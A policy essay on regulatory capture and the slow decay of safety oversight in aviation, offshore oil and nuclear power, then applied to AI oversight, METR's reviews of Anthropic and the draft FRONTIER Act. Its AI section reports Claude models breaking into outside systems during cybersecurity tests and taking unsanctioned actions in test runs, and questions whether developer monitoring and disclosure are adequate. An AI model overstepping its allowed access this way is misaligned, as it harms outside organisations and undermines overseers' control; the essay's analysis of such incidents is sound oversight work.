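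The FAA's closeness to Southwest Airlines weakened its oversight. An FAA inspector had apparently warned about cracks in Southwest's planes as early as 2003, but nothing happened because the official overseeing the airline's maintenance was close to its senior managers. FAA staff let Southwest fly planes with problems and even told it about upcoming inspections. In 2007 it emerged that many of its planes had violated a safety directive and that some had fatigue cracks.

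Reiss considers several ways to tell healthy collaboration from capture and finds none reliable. Good results are one sign, but they come too late to guide officials. Another is outside groups that can balance the industry, but these may not exist or may have mixed motives. A pilots' union, for example, wants safe planes but also wants airlines to be profitable and hire more pilots.

Her two examples suggest that a more practical test is what information each side gains. The reporting programmes gave the FAA knowledge it lacked. At Southwest, FAA officials ignored their own inspector's findings and gave the airline information that made inspections less useful. By this test, the MMS's research with oil companies looks defensible, but its habit of warning operators about inspections does not.

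### Slow decay and open reversal

Much of the weakening in the Gulf before 2010, such as the drop in follow-up inspections, happened without any announcement. It could continue partly because few people outside the agency were paying attention.

The NRC's new orders, the offshore merger and the return of Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026 were different, because officials announced them and gave their reasons. They might well have made the same decisions even if everyone had remembered the earlier disasters vividly.

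Fading attention may better explain why they met so little resistance. In the summer of 2010, abolishing a separate offshore safety bureau would probably have caused an uproar. In 2026 the merger drew some objections but took effect at once. This explanation also has limits, since the FAA restored Boeing's authority only two and a half years after a panel blew off one of its planes, when many passengers must still have remembered it.

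A decision made in public can also escape attention because its details are technical. The 2018 aviation law was public, but few voters would have noticed its provisions on delegation. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* connects this with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's account of "quiet politics", in which businesses gain influence through their expertise, ability to frame an issue and access to the committees that write the rules.

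An open reversal can also lead to slow decay. The Interior Department announced its merger before deciding how the new agency would organise safety enforcement. If enforcement later loses staff or authority, it may happen through a series of unannounced internal decisions.

### Correction or decay?

Some loosening may be desirable. Carrigan warns that a disaster can briefly change how people see a risk, and that rules adopted during that time can commit the public to a policy it doesn't want in the long run. The coal mine studies also suggest that companies can become more cautious after an accident than the safety gains justify.

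In principle, we can tell whether dropping a rule is a correction or a harm to the public by comparing the rule's costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and guards against an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 1 in 500. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 1,000, it prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, and dropping it would be a correction. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100, it prevents an average of $100 million a year, and dropping it would make the public worse off.

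Those two estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the NRC's figures for the chance of a core melting have sometimes been at least that uncertain. So the calculation often won't settle the matter, and it becomes important to look at how an agency loosened its oversight and what it did next. Several things would point to correction:

- Officials can name the rule they are relaxing, what it costs and why it prevents little harm.
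- The agency keeps enough skilled staff to notice if they were wrong, and moves the effort it saves to larger risks.
- Officials say beforehand what results would make them restore the rule.
- Independent inspectors who recheck a sample of sites find no increase in serious faults.

Decay would look more like a general reduction in checks, with no analysis of which ones mattered and fewer people left to find out. Whether the industry asked for a change doesn't show if it is decay or a correction, since companies can lobby for a correction as easily as for a harmful exemption.

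By these standards, the NRC's decision to narrow its expert panel's role looks like a correction. Its decision to let some plants test important valves less often is more worrying, because the agency didn't properly explain why the change was safe. The FAA compared its own inspectors with Boeing's, which is a point in its favour, but outsiders can't check the result without the figures.

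## Which safeguards slow the decay?

A safeguard works only against the cause it was designed for. Shapiro's *Old and New Capture* recommends conflict-of-interest rules and greater openness where officials favour the industry, and simpler procedures and bigger budgets where they are merely overstretched. The two remedies can conflict, because every new ethics or disclosure rule takes up some of a small agency's time.

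### Separating safety from promotion

On 6 July 1988, explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea and killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both promoting oil production and overseeing offshore safety, and a public inquiry under Lord Cullen found its inspections superficial. In 1991 the government transferred offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator. Soon afterwards every installation had to have a safety case, a requirement that the US oil industry helped to block in the United States.

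Putting safety inspectors in a separate agency protects them from a boss who also has to answer for production. Britain introduced this separation along with the safety case, so it is hard to say how much it achieved by itself. It didn't guarantee good maintenance. When HSE inspected about 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found widespread problems with the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. But HSE looked for these problems and published what it found, which suggests that it was still fairly independent 16 years after the separation.

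Japan's record is also mixed. Before the Fukushima meltdowns, its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from that ministry, opened in September 2012. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because the owner of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner disclosed that staff might have selected earthquake data improperly. But in February 2023, when the government wanted to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, the commissioners approved the rule change this required by four votes to one. The dissenter, a geologist, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

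Norway split offshore safety from the management of its oil resources in 2004. The safety regulator, now called Havtil, answered to the labour ministry when state auditors examined it in 2019. *Instruks for Havindustritilsynet 2025* (Energidepartementet, 2025), the energy ministry's instructions to the agency, shows that Havtil answered to that ministry by 2025. Havtil is still a separate agency, but the energy ministry is also responsible for oil production, so a government can undo part of a separation without changing the agency itself.

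### Funding outside the annual budget

A regulator funded by general taxation is exposed to cuts, as New Zealand's mine inspectors found before the Pike River explosion. According to Black, their managers also put limits on trips to North Island mines because the money came out of the South Island's budget. Protecting the regulator's total budget would not have prevented those limits.

Charging the industry is the usual alternative. British law requires health, safety and environmental regulators to recover the cost of their inspections. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England found that this requirement could strain relations with the companies and have an "unwanted effect" on the regulators' work. A company that pays for each inspection has an extra reason to argue that it needs fewer.

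Fees also don't make an agency independent if legislators still decide how much it may spend. In 1998, a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third, even though fees from the companies it licensed already covered nearly all of it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, had stronger protection because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, calls a separate budget one of the most important parts of an agency's independence. Republican senators vowed to block the bureau's appointments until Congress changed the arrangement. The separate budget kept the bureau out of annual budget fights for over a decade, but it did not stop the bureau's own acting director, a Trump appointee, from declining the next payment from the Federal Reserve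 in February 2025. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

### Terms of office, later jobs and rotation

A fixed term is supposed to let officials make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. Several such protections failed in the United States in 2025. Besides dismissing an NRC commissioner, President Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, before his term ended. In January he had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. They included those for the Interior and Transportation departments, whose offices had produced much of the evidence about offshore inspections and Boeing. These protections therefore work only if presidents respect them or courts enforce them.

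McDonnell favours a five-member commission over a single director, mainly because it brings more viewpoints into decisions. A commission might also make removals less damaging, since a president would have to replace several members to control the agency. But fixed terms protect lax officials as well as strict ones.

Limits on later industry jobs are meant to weaken the incentive in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, where the prospect of a good job keeps officials lenient. After the Southwest Airlines scandal, the FAA barred airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the agency for two years if the inspector had recently overseen them. The inspector could still work for the airline and advise colleagues on how to handle the FAA, so most of the reward for leniency remained. Japan's nuclear law instead restricts moves within government, generally barring the regulator's staff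 from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they won't regulate with their next post in mind. Under stricter bans, an agency that recruits from industry, as the US offshore regulator did, may struggle to attract engineers because they could never go back.

Rotation is meant to stop inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. Rotation did not help the inspector at Davis-Besse recognise the rust as a danger, and it can make such mistakes more likely because a newcomer doesn't know what the equipment looked like five years earlier. It would also have done little in the Gulf of Mexico, where many inspectors had relatives in the oil industry and moving to another platform would not have removed those ties. Overlapping postings, with one inspector always familiar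 with the site, would reduce the loss of knowledge.

### Independent accident investigators

An agency that investigates an accident may have to decide whether its own mistakes contributed. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent from 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The NTSB cannot write rules or impose fines, so companies have less to gain from influencing it than from influencing a regulator.

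The board's lack of power also makes it easy to ignore. Around 1970 it began recommending automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. But the board kept recommending them for nearly 40 years, long after the public had forgotten the accidents that prompted the proposal.

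Investigators usually identify a hazard only after it has killed people. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found that planes and helicopters had come too close together near the airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it.

Shapiro proposes a similar commission to investigate regulators after obvious failures. It would examine whether industry influence or a lack of resources was to blame, which would help legislators choose the right remedy. His model is the US Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Trump administration proposed closing that board in its 2026 budget request, so such a commission would need protection too.

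### Outside audits

Auditors can find weakness before an accident. Norway's offshore regulator had an excellent reputation abroad, but in January 2019 the country's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, published a harsh assessment of it, based mainly on the years 2013 to 2017. *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* concludes that in the cases the auditors studied, the agency's supervision had little effect on how companies managed safety. The agency had allowed production to start at Goliat, an Arctic oil platform, before its safety was properly assured. The auditors wanted the agency to check more often that companies had corrected violations and to use tougher sanctions when they had not. They also found that the labour ministry did not collect the information it needed to judge whether the agency was effective.

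The auditors found that the agency generally followed up accidents and reports of concern well. Its director, Anne Myhrvold, said in Havtil's *Honestly speaking* that the finding about limited effect was tough to read.

This audit was useful because it followed particular cases to see whether companies had changed their behaviour. A count of inspections could have looked healthy even if they hadn't. But the audit was not part of a regular schedule. *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (newsinenglish.no, 2019) reports that the environmental group Bellona had asked for an audit and had been warning about the agency for years. A fixed schedule would make scrutiny less dependent on complaints.

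McDonnell describes inspectors general and similar offices as "regulatory contrarians". They are attached to an agency but independent of it, and they can only persuade. He worries mainly that agencies won't listen to them, but the choice of members matters too. The Office of Financial Research, which Congress set up in 2010 to look for dangers in the financial system, started with an advisory committee made up only of economists, many with links to the industry. McDonnell doubted that they would ask awkward questions.

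### Tripartism

In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed what they called tripartism. The state would give a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in its negotiations with companies, and to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator does not. A company that won over the officials would gain little unless it also won over the group. To make winning over the group harder, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. Their proposal could also fail if a group were so hostile that companies stopped sharing information.

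Norway uses a milder version, in which unions represent workers rather than the general public and cannot prosecute companies. Havtil's *Årsrapport 2025* describes a permanent Safety Forum where authorities, employers and unions meet. They also discuss regulations in another forum. Workers elect safety delegates who can stop dangerous work. In July 2026, delegates halted the use of the AW189 helicopter, but Havtil lifted the halt (Stangeland 2026, *Verneombudene stoppet AW189*). Two months later, Havtil notified two oil companies that it planned to issue orders over noise in the same model. Employees had reported tinnitus, headaches, nausea and changes in their hearing (Paulsen and Kvamme 2026, *Varsler pålegg til Equinor og Vår Energi etter støyutfordringer*). Havtil's notice suggests that at least some of the workers' complaints had substance.

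Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. Berit Søgnen Sandven represented an engineers' union in a group of officials, employers and unions that reviewed offshore safety for the government. In Tu.no's *Mange ansatte i olje- og havindustri syns det er krevende å si ifra* (2026), she wrote that about a quarter of employees at onshore plants and nearly a third offshore say they find it hard to speak up about safety. In September, Havtil published an inquiry into Hammerfest LNG, a gas plant where workers had been exposed to harmful substances. According to Andersen's *Havtilsynet om Melkøya-gransking* (2026), the agency had learned of some incidents only from the media because nobody had reported them. The inquiry found low exposure levels but serious problems with the plant's working environment and risk management.

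These findings make Norway's good safety statistics harder to interpret. Havtil's *Annual Report 2025* describes safety as stable and high, with indicators of potential major accidents at onshore plants at their lowest recorded level. The chemical exposures at Hammerfest are a different kind of incident, so they don't refute that claim. But a low count is somewhat suspect where workers feel pressure not to report. Union involvement helps only if members feel free to tell their unions what is happening.

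### Should crisis laws expire?

Sunset clauses force legislators to look at a law again. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators in a financial crisis have to act before anyone knows what caused it, so they adopt proposals that were already available. For example, Congress copied an auditing requirement in its 2002 corporate fraud law from a 1991 banking law, without analysing whether it suited every public company. Congress then took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from the requirement.

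Romano proposes that every crisis law expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts it. Each law would set criteria for judging its results, and a panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing it. If congressional committees failed to act by a deadline, the panel's recommendation would automatically go to a vote.

Romano's evidence comes mostly from US states, 35 of which passed laws in the late 1970s to review their agencies in this way. The reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others, but by 1990 many states had tired of the time and expense they required. She acknowledges that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Kysar (2011) disputes the central claim that temporary laws give legislators better information or more flexibility.

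Coffee objects to the timing. If his regulatory sine curve is right, the vote would come when the public had lost interest and the industry had regained its influence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 passed almost entirely on party lines. Five years later, the party that had opposed it controlled both houses of Congress.

Romano replies that public hearings would be harder for an industry to dominate than an agency's obscure rule-making, and that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby constantly. But Coffee doubts that investors' usual representatives would oppose the banks over the risk of another financial crash, because limits on that risk may reduce lending and employment. Unions in a dangerous industry can face the same conflict between safety and jobs.

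Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, adds that companies might lobby less fiercely if they knew they would get a second chance. She would also let legislators assume that a rule regulators hadn't finished by the review was probably misconceived. That would give companies a good reason to stall, though Romano thinks long delays more often reflect a bad rule than deliberate obstruction.

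Another danger is that a safeguard needing periodic renewal can lapse despite wide support, as a US chemical security programme did in 2023. The programme began in 2007, and Congress renewed it every few years. It covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, according to NAM's *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. The chemical industry's main trade association wanted to keep it, as Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. But the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) recounts that an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate was blocked on 26 July, shortly before the recess, and the programme expired two days later. The government cancelled the programme's inspections, although it still employed about 100 inspectors.

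So a law can expire even when the industry and nearly all the legislators who voted on it want it to continue. A sunset clause makes a law's supporters overcome the many obstacles in Congress that would normally face those trying to repeal it. Even if each renewal had a 90% chance of success, a law that needed renewing every five years would have only about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of getting through six renewals. It could easily lapse before a disaster that happens on average once in 30 years. Romano's automatic vote might have saved the chemical programme, but it couldn't eliminate this risk.

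### Review without expiry

McDonnell and Taub both propose keeping the law in force while requiring a review. McDonnell thinks US financial regulation has been about as strict as it should be over the long run, but that it tightens and loosens at the wrong times. He considers it "foolhardy" to expect Congress to renew tough rules during a boom. Instead, he would have independent experts review a law after about five years against criteria set in advance, and propose amendments or even repeal.

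Taub (2014), in *Regulating in the Light*, calls for "sunlight hearings", where the people who campaigned for the law would return to compare its results with what they had been promised, and companies could ask publicly for relief. The hearings would bring back some of the supporters who, in Bernstein's account of ageing agencies, drift away after they win.

Legislators can ignore a review, leaving the public with a flawed law that may be expensive. But if they miss a sunset deadline, the public loses the good parts of the law along with the bad. For rare disasters that do enormous damage, losing the law seems the worse mistake. Legislators could also combine the proposals by taking Romano's expert panel and guaranteed vote but leaving the law in force if the vote fails.

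### Statutes, regulations and orders

Executive and departmental orders are quick to adopt and reverse, as the split and later merger of the US offshore regulator showed. Changing a regulation is slower, because an agency must normally invite public comment and give reasons that a court will accept. McDonnell hopes that judges can block badly reasoned deregulation as well as badly reasoned rules, though strict judges may also strike down good rules. Repealing a statute is hardest. Romano complains that Congress took decades to end the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933, though someone who thought the separation was wise would call that slowness a success.

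But agencies may not do what a statute requires. The 1978 offshore law required yearly inspections, which the Gulf offices failed to complete. According to figures Romano cites, four years after Dodd-Frank, regulators had missed 45% of its deadlines for new rules and had not proposed almost a quarter of the rules it required. A statutory duty is more likely to last if outsiders can see when an agency has broken it. A requirement to publish the number of qualified inspectors every year is much easier to enforce than a requirement to maintain adequate staff.

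### Questions for a new oversight body

- Who can cut its budget, and could its own head refuse the money?
- Does any official above it also have to answer for the industry's growth?
- Who can dismiss its leaders and its inspector general, and who would stop an unlawful dismissal?
- Which industry jobs can its staff take when they leave, and how soon?
- Can its staff check a company's calculations without the company's help?
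- Who regularly rechecks a sample of its decisions, and who investigates after it fails?
- Which outsiders see the same information as its officials, and what can they do if the officials don't act?
- What happens to its powers if legislators miss a deadline?
- Which of these protections could one person remove by signing an order?

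## Is AI oversight exposed to the same pressures?

In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" can refer to two charges. One is that large developers want rules that would burden smaller rivals, much as Stigler described. The other is that whoever oversees the developers will go easy on them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

### Two charges with one name

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the first charge. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A year later he criticised a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that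 Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold can have this effect, because more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 and proposed a plan for legislation in November. Axios reported that Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture".

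Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in August, saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Some supporters of regulation are wary too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants the government to act but doesn't want it to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

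A large AI developer could gain both a barrier against rivals and a lenient overseer. Suppose a new agency must approve every advanced model, and preparing an application costs $30 million a year. A developer with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on this, while a start-up with $60 million would spend half. Suppose also that the agency's reviewers know the large developer's staff, trust its test results and approve its models quickly, but examine the unfamiliar start-up at length. The MMS similarly trusted the major oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico and concentrated on the newcomers.

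The two problems need different remedies. Exempting small companies would answer Sacks's objection to the bill but would not make an agency any stricter with Anthropic.

### What AI policy experts expected in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts anonymously in January and February 2024 to find out which kind of capture they feared and how it might happen. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

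| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Funding or promoting academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. One of those three dismissed the idea because training a leading model can cost a billion dollars, which is already a far higher barrier than any regulation. Another said developers had no such aim because their products were not yet a commercial success. That is no longer true, so the interviews are weaker evidence against Sacks's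 charge now than in 2024.

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not whether it changed any policy, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a clear account of the public interest, which is hard to give when experts disagree this much about what regulation is for.

Later work has mostly explained why AI oversight might be vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the gap between what companies and officials know, and warns that lawmakers hurrying to protect the public may invite capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, classifies the industry's tactics, though a classification can't show which of them worked. It recommends remedies that campaigners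 have sought against tobacco, drug and oil companies, such as binding rules for dealings between officials and industry.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It expects many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, to try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes. Those groups could push the regulator to be too strict, which could harm the public as much as capture by the regulated industry would.

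### How developers could influence an overseer

A handful of companies hold the most capable models, employ many of the people who understand them best, and can pay far more than a government can. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s because few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after working in government. Another expected companies to compete to hire the officials who wrote the first AI rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, later joined OpenAI, a move he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. One career move isn't evidence of leniency, but in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, officials have an incentive to be lenient as long as they can see which of their predecessors found good jobs.

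Companies also supply much of the evidence about their own models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, assessed how well the model could do AI research. In its September summary, METR (2026) said it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

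A company that is trying to be open can still give an incomplete account. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing files for METR, so the outside check helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

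How a company interprets its evidence also matters. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled this better.

Finally, governments buy AI from the companies they may regulate, and an agency that depends on a model has a reason not to restrict it. The US government has still been hard on one supplier. The Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began winding down its use of the company's models, although the National Security Agency, part of the same department, kept its contract. The dispute was about what the military could do with the models, so it is poor evidence of how officials would treat a useful model that turned out to be unsafe.

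### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, as "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the rating had been "very low" in February. On 20 October METR published its assessment of the report's rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

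The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

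Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, there will be less reason for reassurance as they improve.

Anthropic decided what the reviewers could see and had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed some wording after its comments but none of their conclusions. This arrangement did produce a critical review, but if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed. The company had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that none of the four could veto.

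Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

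The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published at the same time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but although METR saw more than before, the public saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions and has little means of checking them.

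Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, accepts free use of AI models though it refuses cash, and works under an arrangement that Anthropic can end at will. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and METR has none. METR's staff are more independent than the members of Boeing's ODA unit, who worked for the company they were checking, but no regulator backs them.

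So far, METR's published work does not seem especially lenient. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's willingness to be strict.

### Changes at existing AI bodies

The US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, tested models by agreement with their developers and could not block a release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing, and presented the change as a move away from burdensome regulation. The administration had announced this direction in February, when Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer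 moment* recalls. The change was an open policy choice, but it could still lead to a decay in oversight if the centre loses skilled testers or companies stop giving it early access. The renaming is not evidence that either has happened.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would have moved them to as late as December 2027. The Commission made this choice openly, and nobody had enforced those duties yet, so this was not a case of enforcement weakening over time. Regulatory capture is a more plausible charge, because companies had lobbied for simpler rules. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so a critic would have to show that lobbying caused an appreciable part of the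 delay and that the delay harmed the public.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus towards security and crime. Its later work suggests that it kept its expertise and willingness to embarrass a developer. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, so the report also exposed a weakness in its own methods. It has since changed that practice.

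Companies can loosen their own safety policies more easily than governments can change a law. Anthropic needed neither a legislative vote nor a public consultation to adopt the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, complained that this version had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

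### How AI may be different

Coffee's sine curve starts with a crisis that makes oversight strict. AI has had worrying incidents, but no AI disaster has yet led to the creation of a regulator, as mid-air collisions led to the creation of the FAA. AI oversight has therefore not had a strict period from which to decline. This is only partly reassuring, because rules that are weak from the start may do as little good as rules that have weakened over time.

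Public concern about AI rose in 2026. In September, METR's president mentioned the recent rise in interest and concern at a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That month, Sacks complained that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Several AI companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. This fits the alarmed stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, a stage he says does not last.

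Outsiders can also check some of the companies' claims. Only FirstEnergy and the NRC could inspect the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, but anyone can test a released AI model, and rival developers have a commercial reason to publicise its faults. For a review in March, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's private evidence with outside research and its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6. However, outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and Anthropic's August report disclosed one that the company has no plans to release. They also couldn't have learned from testing a released model that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations.

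Downs thought people lose interest in a problem partly because it stops being exciting. New AI models arrive every few months, which may keep AI in the news. But attention to AI doesn't guarantee attention to the details of oversight. The Next Web observed that most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, but considered the missing filters more serious. Rapid progress can also make officials' knowledge out of date, as the move into deeper water did at the MMS.

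## Do AI oversight proposals plan for decay?

Congress has not yet created a regulator for frontier AI, so it can still decide how well to protect one from decay. By early December 2026, it had three main proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

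The proposals differ in who does the evaluating and how much power the government has. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would also rely on private evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

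The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, is 74 pages long and shows in detail what its drafters did and didn't plan for. A later revision by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, keeps the private evaluators but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the revision.

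### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

The July bill has three tiers of developers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of learning of it.
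- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the framework.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

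A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

| Question | July FRONTIER Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds the overseer? | Developers' fees pay for a register of developers | No funding for its other work |
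| Who can dismiss its head? | The Commerce Secretary, who also makes the appointment | No fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Who chooses and pays the evaluators? | The developer | Most conflict-of-interest rules come later |
| What limits officials' later industry jobs? | Nothing beyond general federal ethics rules | No limit specific to AI |
| Who audits the overseer? | GAO reports every year on the verifiers | No scheduled audit of the Under Secretary |
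| What does the public see? | Redacted reports and final emergency orders | No required notice when the Secretary ignores a warning |
| How do technical thresholds change? | The Under Secretary reviews them every two years | They can only go up |
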